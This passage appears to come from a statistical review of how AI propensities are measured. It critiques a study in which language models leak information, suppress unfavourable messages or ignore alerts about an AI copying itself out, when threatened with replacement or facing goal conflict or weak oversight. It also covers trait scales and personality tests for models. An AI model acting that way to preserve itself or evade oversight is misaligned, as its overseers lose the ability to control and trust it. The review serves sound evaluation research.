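Relative measures also don't show how many incidents a change adds. *What's the Risk* notes that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% have the same risk ratio. Odds ratios have the same weakness. Going from 1% to 2% and going from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, but over 10,000 trials the first adds 100 incidents and the second adds about 1,700. Someone studying what influences a model's choices can reasonably treat these two changes as equal, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model has to account for the difference in incidents.

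A less familiar problem is that the odds ratio for a whole group can differ from the ratio that holds in every part of it. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. Rate differences and risk ratios don't have this property. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes an imaginary trial in which a treatment multiplies everybody's odds of an outcome by ten, but people differ widely in their starting risk. A person at 4.7% goes to 33%, and a person at 88% goes to 98.7%. The average rate goes from 50% to about 62%, an odds ratio of only 1.6, even though the randomisation is sound. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) restates the practical consequence that adjusting for another cause of the outcome can change an odds ratio even when there is no confounding.

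Pooling scenarios can distort comparisons between language models. Suppose that a threat multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by four in every scenario for two models. The first model's rate rises from 50% to 80% in every scenario. The second model's rate rises from 5% to 17% in half the scenarios and from 95% to 99% in the rest, so its average rises from 50% to 58%, an odds ratio of 1.4. A researcher who pooled the scenarios would conclude that the second model is much less sensitive to threats, although the threat has the same effect on the odds for both models in every scenario.

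Järviniemi and colleagues prevent this by giving each scenario its own baseline in the regression. But they also varied secondary details, such as how theatrical a security alert sounds, and left these out of their main regression. Some of these details had large effects, so the published odds ratios, which average over them, are probably somewhat smaller than the effects within any one version of a scenario.

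Log-odds are still a sensible scale for fitting the data. Daniel and colleagues show that noncollapsibility comes from bending the scale to keep predicted rates between 0% and 100%, so the other usual scales that respect both limits have the same problem. The remedy for reporting is simple, though they say it is surprisingly often ignored. The researcher uses the fitted regression to predict the average rate with the feature present in every trial and with it absent in every trial, then compares the two averages. Readers are unlikely to misread either figure if the report gives both, such as "odds ratio 1.5" and "from 21% to 28%".

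### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The study varies 12 factors. Six are "strategic", meaning that they change how useful an unsanctioned action would be to an agent pursuing a goal. This idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The thesis makes no prediction about the other six factors. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division as a judgement call. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions an operator gives a model.

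| Factor | Group | Number of values | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal instruction | Strategic | 2 | Whether the system prompt states a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | 2 | Whether the humans' aims clash with the model's |
| Threat | Strategic | 3 | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none |
| Action oversight | Strategic | 2 | Whether a person seems likely to review the model's actions |
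| Action efficacy | Strategic | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned action would have its intended effect |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | 8 | Who can supposedly read the model's written reasoning |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Non-strategic | 5 | From encouraging creativity to ruling out misaligned actions |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | 5 | From acting alone to deferring to humans |
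| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | 6 | How the model should think about its task |
| Filler richness | Non-strategic | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | Non-strategic | 8 | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | 8 | The label the model should put around its reasoning |

The 11 environments are variations on six scenarios. In three of them, the model handles a company's email and can ignore an alert or leak information. In three more, it sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that is unfavourable to the model. In two, it is a security analyst reviewing alerts, including one about an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. In the remaining three, it filters spam, drafts emails for an employee, or checks transcripts of its own copies for cheating. Some factors don't apply to every scenario.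 For example, the spam filter and transcript review have no goal conflict, so the regression sets that effect to zero there.

With all the factors included, an environment has about 7.4 million possible combinations of values. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 trials in total, across 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so nearly all combinations went untested. The effects can still be estimated because a program drew each factor's value at random, independently of the others. Trials with and without a threat therefore have, on average, the same mix of values for the other factors.

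Järviniemi and colleagues drew the factors unevenly, with goal conflict present in 75% of trials and the unsanctioned action effective in 85%, because they wanted more trials under the conditions they expected to produce the behaviour. But an 85/15 split gives only about half as much information about a factor's effect as an even one.

GPT-5 scored each transcript against a written description of the behaviour in that environment. The researchers revised these descriptions until errors were rare. In total, GPT-5 classified 132,669 trials as unsanctioned.

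Järviniemi and Makins also pre-registered the study by publishing their questions, priors and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because of its result. Järviniemi and colleagues report three departures from the plan. They dropped three expensive OpenAI models, measured explanatory power against a different baseline, and used one regression with all 12 factors instead of separate ones for the strategic and non-strategic groups. They report that the two changes to the analysis made very little difference to the results.

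### The regression

For one language model in one environment, the regression is

log[p/(1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

or, solved for the probability of unsanctioned behaviour,

p = 1/[1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))]

Here F₁ is the value of the first factor in a given trial, and c₁ assigns a number to each possible value. The intercept b is the log-odds of misbehaviour when all the effects are zero, so if b is −3, the model misbehaves in 4.7% of such trials. If a goal conflict adds 0.4, the rate rises to 6.9%. If the system prompt also requires the model to consult humans, and this subtracts 0.7, the rate falls to 3.6%. Because the effects are added together, the regression assumes that a goal conflict changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever values the other factors take.

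When Järviniemi and colleagues combine several models or environments, they give each pair of model M and environment E its own intercept, b_{M,E}, and use the same 12 sets of effects for all pairs. A fit to six models in 11 environments therefore has 66 intercepts and one estimate of the effect of goal conflict. The separate intercepts account for the large differences in baseline rate between pairs. Without them, these differences would shrink the odds ratios, as Daniel and colleagues describe.

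The priors are

b_{M,E} ~ Normal(−3, 3)

cᵢ(f) ~ Normal(0, 1)

for every pair and for every value f of every factor, each independent of the rest. If the second number in each is a standard deviation, the intercept's prior is centred on a rate of 4.7% and gives 95% probability to rates between about 0.01% and 95%, which is very broad. The prior on effects is less so. It implies a 50% chance that switching between two given values of a factor changes the odds by a factor of more than 2.6 in one direction or the other. This is a larger effect than most of those in the results. It hardly matters with thousands of trials and plenty of unsanctioned behaviour, but it can matter in environments where a model almost never misbehaves.

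The study uses the HiBayES software of Luettgau and colleagues, but this regression doesn't use partial pooling. Its priors are independent, so the estimated baseline in one environment isn't drawn towards the baselines in others.

The individual contributions in this equation are not identifiable, because different values can give the same probability for every trial. Suppose that b is −3 and that goal conflict contributes 0.6 when present and 0.2 when absent. Raising b to −2.6 and changing the contributions to 0.2 and −0.2 leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish the two versions. The difference between the contributions is 0.4 in both versions, and it is identifiable. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore shift each factor's contributions after fitting so that they sum to zero. For factors with two values, they plot only the difference.

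For a factor with more values, effects are then measured from the plain average over the values on the list. An instruction can therefore look strongly protective partly because the list also includes one that encourages the behaviour. The difference between two particular instructions doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

### Which factors mattered

Four factors stood out: goal instruction, goal conflict, the anti-misalignment instruction and the independence instruction. UK AISI estimates the effect of each of the two goal factors at roughly 1.5. The date and the reasoning tag had almost no influence, although one tag name that is common in published alignment tests had a small effect on the most capable models. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to behave differently when they see this name.

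Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the regression separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment, to see whether effects went in the direction they expected. When there was a statistically clear difference between two values of goal instruction or goal conflict, the effect was to increase unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. Threats and reasoning privacy had less consistent effects. The effects of oversight and efficacy were less consistent still, and seldom clear.

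If a factor did nothing, about one fit in 20 would show a clear effect by chance, with these effects split evenly between the two directions. So 92% is far from chance, even though models from one developer resemble each other and several environments share a scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues take the consistency as a sign of a general propensity rather than a quirk of particular models or environments. That seems right, but the propensity may be to follow instructions rather than to scheme. A model that simply does what its system prompt tells it would also favour the goal stated there. The anti-misalignment and independence instructions had consistent effects too, which fits this simpler explanation.

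Goal conflict had the largest effects on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, especially in the environment where the model drafts emails. An employee asks the model to send a colleague an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the judge scores a failure to send it as unsanctioned. Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 1,326 of 2,498 trials. The three models almost never failed to send it without a goal conflict, and three quarters of trials had one, so Sonnet's failure rate when a conflict was present must have been around 70%.

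But the transcripts look fairly innocent. The models often asked the employee for clarification before proceeding. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length about its instructions to protect the company's interests, then listed the likely downsides of reopening the decision and asked whether it should send the email as requested. Järviniemi and colleagues say that the reasoning isn't obviously misaligned, and that a sharper conflict may give a model a better reason to check with its user. If so, the regression is right that the models are highly sensitive to goal conflict, but this sensitivity is closer to caution than to disloyalty.

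When a behaviour almost never occurs without the conflict, the data set no clear upper limit on the odds ratio. Baselines of 0.1% and 0.01% fit the data about equally well but imply odds ratios that differ tenfold, so the prior largely determines the size of the estimate.

Action efficacy, the factor that tests whether a model acts for the sake of an outcome, had small effects, which is potentially the most informative result in the study. Järviniemi and colleagues see some evidence here that models respond more to what is prominent in the story than to consequences. However, they don't know whether the models believed what the scenario implied about efficacy, and they conveyed efficacy more subtly than the other strategic factors. Goal conflicts were discussed explicitly for several paragraphs, whereas the only sign that an action would be ineffective might be a note that a person reviews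 outgoing emails, or a meeting in the user's calendar. A person skimming the scenario could easily miss that, so I would give the result little weight until someone repeats it with equally prominent cues.

### How much the strategic factors explain

The pre-registered headline question was how much of the behaviour strategic factors explain. Järviniemi and colleagues fit four regressions to each language model's trials and record how well each one fits, as a log-likelihood. A is the log-likelihood with only the strategic factors, B with only the non-strategic ones, C with all 12, and D with none, which leaves just the intercepts. Subtracting D from the others gives the improvements A′, B′ and C′. The share of the explanation that belongs to the strategic factors is then

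(A′ − B′ + C′)/2C′

This is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Each member receives the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the log-likelihood by 60, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 if they come first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they come second. The average is 55 out of 100, so their share is 55%. The non-strategic factors add 50 or 40, so their share is 45%. The formula gives the same answer for the strategic factors: (60 − 50 + 100)/200 = 0.55.

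The strategic share was slightly over half, and it fell between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with conclusive data. This share is hard to interpret. Improvements of 6, 5 and 10 would also give 55%, so a model that barely responds to anything can have the same share as one that responds strongly to everything. UK AISI concedes that the split is "somewhat arbitrary" because it depends on which factors the researchers chose. If a single instruction accounted for 30 of the 45 non-strategic points, leaving it out of the study would raise the strategic share to nearly 80%.

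The share also depends on how often each value of a factor is sampled. A rare value explains little of the variation between trials, however strong its effect. The three instructions against unwanted or misaligned actions together appeared in 15% of trials. If they had appeared in half, the non-strategic share would have been larger, even with no change in any model's propensities. The non-strategic factors also have more values, so their regression can fit more noise. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they should have corrected for this, and expect a correction to raise the strategic share slightly.

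The results still support the weaker claim that both groups of factors clearly matter. UK AISI goes further and says that they support seeing earlier examples of misbehaviour as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper is more careful, avoiding the word "misaligned" for the behaviour it measures and saying that the work provides no direct evidence on the deeper theoretical questions. The paper's wording is easier to defend, given the innocent-looking transcripts from the email-drafting environment.

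### Trends with capability

To look for trends, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability. They relied mainly on measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. They then fitted one regression to each group and gave each factor an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its effects:

I(Fᵢ) = Σ |cᵢ(f)|, summed over all values f of the factor

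A factor with two values that doubles the odds has effects of +0.35 and −0.35, so it scores 0.69. Because the score adds up the absolute sizes of the effects, giving a factor more values can only increase the score. Järviniemi and colleagues point this out and recommend using the score to compare models, not factors.

Noise inflates the score for the same reason. Suppose a factor with eight values, such as the date, has no effect, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The average absolute error is then about 0.08, and the eight absolute errors add up to roughly 0.6, so the factor would score almost as high as one that doubles the odds. With a quarter of the data, the errors would double and the factor with no effect would score higher.

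Noise also affects comparisons between the groups of models. The trials of the least capable group include about 47,000 cases of unsanctioned behaviour, and those of the most capable group about 11,000. Estimates for the most capable models are therefore probably noisier, which inflates their importance scores. This could create a false rise in importance with capability or hide a real decline.

Neither the scores nor the share of the explanation showed a clear trend for either group of factors. Among individual factors, goal conflict had the most consistent trend, with larger effects in more capable models. This trend depends heavily on the Claude 4.5 models and the email-drafting environment, so the benign explanation applies to it as well. The effect of filler richness varied more closely with the developer than with capability. Irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more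 and Meta's less, had almost no effect on Google's, and gave mixed results for OpenAI's.

### One sensitivity or many

The pooled results all depend on a factor having the same effect in every environment in the fit. The results by environment make this doubtful. Strategic factors explain very different shares of behaviour in drafting emails and in sorting messages, although these are similar tasks in similar offices. If effects differ, a pooled estimate is some average of them, and the researcher has to decide how much weight to give each environment.

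Without reweighting, the regression would give the most weight to the environments with the most informative trials. This would have been a poor choice because the number of trials per pair of model and environment ranged from 122 to 9,844. Järviniemi and colleagues reweight the data so that each language model counts equally. They give each environment that is one of n variations on a scenario a weight of 1/√n. Each of the three email-handling environments thus has a weight of about 0.58, for a total of 1.73, which is a compromise between counting them as three environments and counting them as one.

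Järviniemi and colleagues call the reweighting "somewhat unprincipled". It stops the heavily sampled environments from dominating, but it treats the data as if some environments had fewer trials than they did and others had more. Opus 4.5 had 182 trials in one of the message-sorting environments and 2,420 in the email-drafting one. If the weights fully offset the differences in sample size, each of the 182 trials counts as more than three trials and each of the 2,420 as less than half of one. The regression then understates the uncertainty due to the small sample.

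The alternative that they consider more principled is to treat the effect in each environment as a draw from a distribution around the model's own sensitivity. In symbols, with s for the effect of factor i on model M in environment E,

s_{M,E,i} ~ Normal(S_{M,i}, τᵢ²)

where S_{M,i} is the model's general sensitivity and τᵢ measures how much the effect varies between environments. This is partial pooling again, applied to effects where the earlier examples applied it to rates.

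The statistical model determines the weight each environment gets. Suppose the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.05 in one environment and 0.5 in another. If the effect were the same everywhere, the first environment should get 100 times the weight of the second. But if the effect varies between environments with τ = 0.6, even a perfect measurement in one environment gives only a rough estimate of the general sensitivity, S. The weights are then proportional to 1/(0.36 + 0.0025) and 1/(0.36 + 0.25), a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. A huge sample from one environment therefore counts as a single good observation of S, and an environment with hardly any unsanctioned behaviour has very little effect on the estimate.

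But the number of environments limits the precision. Suppose a goal conflict multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 1.5 on average, and a researcher has 30,000 trials with an overall rate of 20% and a conflict in three quarters of them. If the effect is the same in every environment, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 1.6. If effects vary between environments with a τ of 0.6, then 11 environments give an interval from about 1.05 to 2.1, however many trials each has. If the 11 are variants of only six independent scenarios, the interval runs from 0.9 to 2.4 and includes 1, which would mean no effect. Narrowing it to within about 10% of the true odds ratio on either side would take nearly 140 environments. These figures are optimistic because they treat τ as known, and an estimate of τ from six or 11 cases is very imprecise.

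The τ of 0.6 is invented, and nobody has published an estimate for these environments. The 92% agreement in direction suggests a smaller value for the two goal factors, though it covers only the fits with clear effects. The contrast between the email-drafting and message-sorting environments suggests a larger value for at least some factors. If τ were 0.6 and the average odds ratio were 1.5, a goal conflict would reduce unsanctioned behaviour in about a quarter of new environments.

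Järviniemi and colleagues rejected this approach because getting narrow intervals would have required many more environments than they could build. That practical problem is real, but it doesn't justify trusting the narrow intervals from the pooled regression, which describe the average effect in these 11 environments under one particular weighting. Predicting how a model will respond to goal conflicts elsewhere requires the wider interval. Until there are enough environments, publishing a separate estimate for each one at least lets readers see how much the estimates differ.

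More environments are hard to create because each has to accommodate nearly all 12 factors, let them vary independently, and still make sense as a story. Järviniemi and colleagues call this the biggest bottleneck on the number of essentially different environments. They suggest relaxing the design by having language models simulate the environments and describe their relevant features afterwards. Such environments would be easier to produce and less uniform, but their features would no longer vary independently. The regression would then need more data per effect to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. However, a large and varied collection would make it possible to estimate τ.

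## Placing a model on a trait scale

Generalising an effect from 11 environments to others is hard partly because the regression describes each environment only by its baseline. Researchers who use a trait scale describe test situations in more detail. They give each language model one number for its level on a trait such as risk aversion, and give each question numbers that describe how the outcome depends on that trait.

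### Models built for ability

Psychologists developed this approach, called item response theory, for examinations. A question is an item, and whoever answers it is a respondent. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the log-odds of a correct answer are the respondent's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

log[p/(1 − p)] = θ − b

Equivalently, p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A respondent succeeds half the time when their ability equals the difficulty, and 73% of the time when it is one unit higher.

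Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a respondent passes two of them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is about 0.80, the value at which the expected number of passes is also two. In the Rasch model, the estimate is the same whichever two items the respondent passed.

The two-parameter model adds a slope a for each item, known as its discrimination:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a(θ − b)

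With a slope of 2, a respondent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a slope of 1. Items with steeper slopes separate respondents more sharply, so they count for more in the estimate. The same equation works for a propensity if the outcome is whether a behaviour occurred. Then θ is the strength of the tendency, and b is the strength at which the behaviour occurs in half the trials.

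Both statistical models assume that a single trait determines the answers. If a language model gambles freely with money but is careful with files, its "risk aversion" score combines the two tendencies in proportions that depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

They also assume that answers are independent given the trait, so the researcher can multiply their probabilities. Asking each question in a separate conversation stops earlier answers from influencing later ones. It doesn't remove the dependence between answers to questions written from one template, which needs the same correction as repeated trials on one prompt.

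The remaining assumption is that an item works the same way for every language model, so that two models with the same trait level have the same chance of passing it. This assumption can easily fail if the item was in one model's training data, or if researchers tested the models in different ways. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined results on a multiple-choice exam from two public leaderboards and found that estimated abilities shifted systematically between the leaderboards' testing procedures.

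Examiners usually estimate item difficulties and slopes from the answers of many respondents, after fixing the zero and the unit of the scale by convention. Few language models are available as respondents. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying one model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add respondents, so item estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

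### Traits with an acceptable range

More ability never lowers the probability of success in these models, but more of a propensity often does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless respondent takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average, and a timid one takes the $10. Only respondents between these extremes choose the second option, so the probability of success rises with risk aversion and then falls.

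Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure attitudes. People who want much lower taxes and people who want much higher ones both disagree with the statement that taxes are about right. Ideal-point models, also called unfolding models, handle this by making agreement depend on how far the respondent's position is from the statement's. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite two precedents, a 1988 model by David Andrich and a more general 2000 model by James Roberts and colleagues.

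The hump in the gambling example, though, comes from scoring success, not from risk aversion itself. If the researcher recorded whether the respondent took the certain $10, the probability of taking it would simply rise with risk aversion, and the two-parameter model would be enough. Recording the choice would often be better for safety work, where the behaviour matters more than the score. But scoring success puts propensities and capabilities in one framework and can use ordinary benchmarks, which record only right and wrong answers.

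### The 2x2PL model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item an interval from l to u, the range of trait levels at which a respondent is likely to succeed. They multiply two logistic curves, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper limit:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

This model is called the 2x2PL model because its general form has two limits and two slopes. In practice, the paper uses one slope for both sides.

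For the interval from −1 to 1 and a slope of 1, the plain product peaks at σ(1)², or 53%, so even a respondent with the ideal trait level would fail nearly half the time. Dividing by the peak value corrects this but raises the probability of success at the limits to 82%, although the limits are supposed to mark roughly even odds.

The solution is to make the slope steeper for narrow intervals before rescaling. With r as half the width of the interval,

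a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

For the interval from −1 to 1, r is 1, so a slope of 1 becomes e, or about 2.72. The product then peaks at σ(2.72)² = 0.88, so A is 1/0.88 = 1.136. At level 1, the falling curve equals 0.5 and the rising curve equals 0.996, which gives 1.136 × 0.5 × 0.996 = 0.57.

| Trait level | Plain product | Rescaled only | Steeper slope, then rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
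| 0 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 82% | 57% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 7% |
| 3 | 12% | 22% | 0.5% |

The curve is symmetric, so levels −1, −2 and −3 have the same values as levels 1, 2 and 3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that, for a starting slope of 1, the probability of success at the limits is between 50% and 57%, whatever the width. They also prove that removing one limit turns the formula into the two-parameter model, so the formula covers ability as a special case.

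A midpoint alone is not enough to describe an item, because items unaffected by the trait and items that require an exactly neutral respondent both have a midpoint of 0. The formula is undefined for the second kind, whose interval has zero width. As the width shrinks towards zero, failure approaches certainty for even the slightest bias.

To estimate θ, the researcher searches numerically for the value with the highest log-likelihood. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a true θ of −1.5, this gave an estimate of −1.51. A cruder method, choosing the point whose surrounding intervals had the highest success rate, gave −1.09.

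### Complications in estimating the level

The simulation results are reassuring only for favourable conditions, since the data came from the same formula and the intervals varied widely. Real items meet these conditions less well.

A failure doesn't show whether the trait is too high or too low. If every item has the interval from −1 to 1 and a language model passes 7% of them, levels of 2 and −2 fit equally well. Items with other intervals can distinguish the two levels. On an item with the interval from −1 to 3, a model at level 2 has a 90% chance of passing, and a model at level −2 has a 17% chance. One pass therefore favours level 2 by about five to one, and three passes by about 140 to one.

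The peak value of exactly 1 causes another problem. It makes success certain at the midpoint, so a single failure makes the likelihood there zero, however many other items the respondent passed. If a language model with no bias makes one careless mistake in 100 items, each with the interval from −1 to 1, the likelihood has two equal peaks, at about −0.15 and 0.15, and is zero at the true value of 0.

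The error is larger on items that barely depend on the trait. When the interval runs from −3 to 3, one failure in 100 moves the peaks to about −0.58 and 0.58. A maximum success rate slightly below 1 would fix this. If the curve peaked at 99%, one failure in 100 would be the expected result for an unbiased respondent.

The study's method of assigning intervals causes this problem at several points on the scale. GPT-4.1 reads each item and a rubric with whole levels from −3 to 3. It works outwards from 0 in each direction and records the last level at which a respondent would choose the unbiased option more than half the time. Every interval therefore contains 0, and every midpoint is a multiple of 0.5 between −1.5 and 1.5. A single failure at each of these seven midpoints divides the scale into eight stretches, each with its own peak. A search that moves uphill in small steps can stop at the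 wrong peak. Software that caps probabilities just below 1 turns the zeros into deep dips, which are almost as hard to cross.

The recorded limits also don't quite match the curve. If level 1 passes and level 2 fails, GPT-4.1 records a limit of 1, although success may not fall to one half until level 1.5 or later. Estimates of strong biases will therefore tend to be too close to zero.

A different mismatch occurs at the ends of the rubric. One item offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515, and its interval runs from −1 to 3. A respondent with an absolute preference for certainty would always take the $500, the correct answer. But if the fit uses 3 as the upper limit, it gives that respondent only a 54% chance of success. The formula could represent this item by removing the upper limit, but the rubric stops at 3.

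Finally, the scale cannot distinguish a confused model from a biased one. Each item has three options, so a language model that answers at random passes a third of the items. On items with the interval from −1 to 1, a model with a level of about −1.3 or 1.3 would have the same success rate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the questions easy, so that failures should mostly reflect bias instead of inability.

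### Steering twelve models

The experiments cover four traits: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Each trait has about 250 questions according to the paper's main text, but between 348 and 359 according to an appendix. Twelve language models answered them, including GPT-4o, o1 and several open models, the smallest with three billion parameters.

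Each language model answered without a system prompt and with seven graded system prompts, which ranged from an absolute preference for one pole of the trait to an absolute preference for the other. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define steerability as the correlation between the trait level specified in each prompt and the level they estimated from the answers. It was at least 0.9 for 37 of the 48 combinations of language model and trait.

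This shows that the scale usually puts strong and weak biases in the right order, which is a useful check. The result is weaker evidence that the scale measures a propensity, because the prompts dictate the answers. For example, the prompt for strong risk aversion tells the language model to take the safe option unless the risky one has more than twice its expected value or the safe option guarantees a significant loss. A language model that follows this prompt will score as risk-averse, whatever it tends to do without the prompt.

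Five correlations were below 0.7. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret two of them, 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron and 0.60 for GPT-4o, as resistance to prompts about introversion. But Nemotron's low correlation seems to come from a single anomalous estimate. When it was prompted to show an absolute preference for isolation (level −3), its estimated level was 2.74, near the opposite end of the scale. Its other six estimates broadly follow the prompts, and excluding the anomalous one raises the correlation from 0.12 to 0.90.

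GPT-4o's estimate at the same prompt level was 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, so it gives almost no information about the model's position. Gemma 3 had an identical estimate and standard error, so the search probably failed in the same way for both. Leaving out this estimate raises GPT-4o's correlation to 0.99. In all five cases, removing a single estimate brings the correlation to about 0.9 or higher.

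Nemotron's result looks like the mirror-image problem. A language model that strongly prefers isolation will fail most questions where some contact with people is the better choice, and one that strongly prefers company will fail most questions where working alone is better. If the answers contain few successes to distinguish these two kinds of model, the search may settle on the wrong side of the scale.

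The same doubt applies to the most extreme default in the study. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report as extreme risk-seeking. The estimate was −0.27 with a prompt to prefer the largest possible gain unconditionally, and 1.33 with a prompt to have no preference either way. It would be strange if telling the model to seek the largest gain made it much more cautious than giving it no system prompt.

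Recording which option the model chose would settle the direction of most biases without any new trials. The questions offer a natural choice for each pole, but the analysis keeps only whether the answer was correct. In one item, a red car does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one 14.9 and a yellow one 21.2. Choosing the red or the blue car counts as a failure, although the two choices indicate biases in opposite directions.

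Some items also cast doubt on the assumption that only one trait affects the answer. One introversion question asks an AI assistant to book an urgent trip. The assistant can compare prices for weeks, research websites for several hours, or call a travel agent who will finish within minutes. Calling the agent counts as the sociable option. But an assistant that doesn't believe it can make telephone calls might choose the websites, however sociable it is.

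### Added predictive power

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict success on other benchmarks. They trained two versions of a classifier to predict whether a language model would answer an item correctly. The first version's only inputs were 18 ratings of the abilities the item requires, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The second also used the item's propensity intervals.

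The classifier's accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The first test used 360 questions. Half had no answer in the accompanying text, so ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about, should hurt performance. With neutral prompts, average AUROC was 0.673 with abilities alone, 0.689 with the interval for ultracrepidarianism added, and 0.693 with all four traits.

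The second test used six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including questions from the American law school admission test and a civil service exam. The intervals for three traits raised AUROC by an average of 0.019 (p = 0.0068) when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark absent from its training data, with gains for ten of the twelve language models. When training and test items came from the same six benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.38).

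With a gain of 0.019, the classifier correctly orders about two more pairs in every hundred. The p-value is probably too small as a guide to new benchmarks, because its calculation assumes that the twelve gains are independent. They all come from the same six benchmarks, so if the intervals happen to help on one of them, several language models will benefit together.

A more basic limitation is that the classifier's inputs describe the items and don't include the trait levels estimated from the steering questions. The gain therefore supports using intervals to describe questions, as does the finding that replacing each interval with its midpoint made prediction worse in most comparisons. But the gain doesn't support the paper's claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. Testing that claim would require using the curve to predict each language model's behaviour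 on new items from its estimated level and the items' intervals, then comparing the predictions with the results.

### Personality questionnaires

An easier way to get a trait score is to give the model a personality questionnaire, in which the respondent rates how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" apply to them. The most common questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

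Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to validate such questionnaires for language models, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 language models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 statements. To get varied answers from each model, they combined 50 short biographies, such as that of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, with five wordings of the instructions and five of the response scale, producing 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

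"Personality Traits in Large Language Models" first checked reliability, meaning whether statements about the same trait receive consistent answers. The usual measure, Cronbach's α, approaches 1 when the ratings of those statements rise and fall together across respondents. For PaLM 62B, which was not trained to follow instructions, α ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. For the version that was, reliability measures were mostly in the mid to high 0.90s.

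For GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. For the Llama 2 models without instruction training, the correlation was close to zero. Scores also correlated with related measures much as they do in people. For instance, simulated respondents with high agreeableness reported less aggression.

These results show that capable language models can answer consistently in character. They are less informative about a language model's own propensities, because the variation between respondents comes from the biographies and wordings in the prompt. In Takayama and Shimizu's terms, there is still only one respondent. Aggression was also measured with a questionnaire, so a language model that knows how people describe themselves could do well regardless of how it behaves.

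Serapio-García and colleagues looked beyond questionnaires. They shaped a language model's personality with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" at nine levels of intensity, and report that this affected the social media posts it wrote. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites this work as evidence that self-reports after such steering can predict performance on other tasks. But a prompt that describes the model as extremely talkative gives it the same cue for both the questionnaire and the post, so this doesn't show that the model's unprompted self-report predicts anything.

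In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with behaviour more directly. They gave 12 instruction-trained language models a Big Five questionnaire, a self-control questionnaire, and behavioural tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk test, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. In the sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. A changed answer counted as sycophantic.

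About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, for 68% of links in GPT-4o and 82% in the largest Qwen model, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

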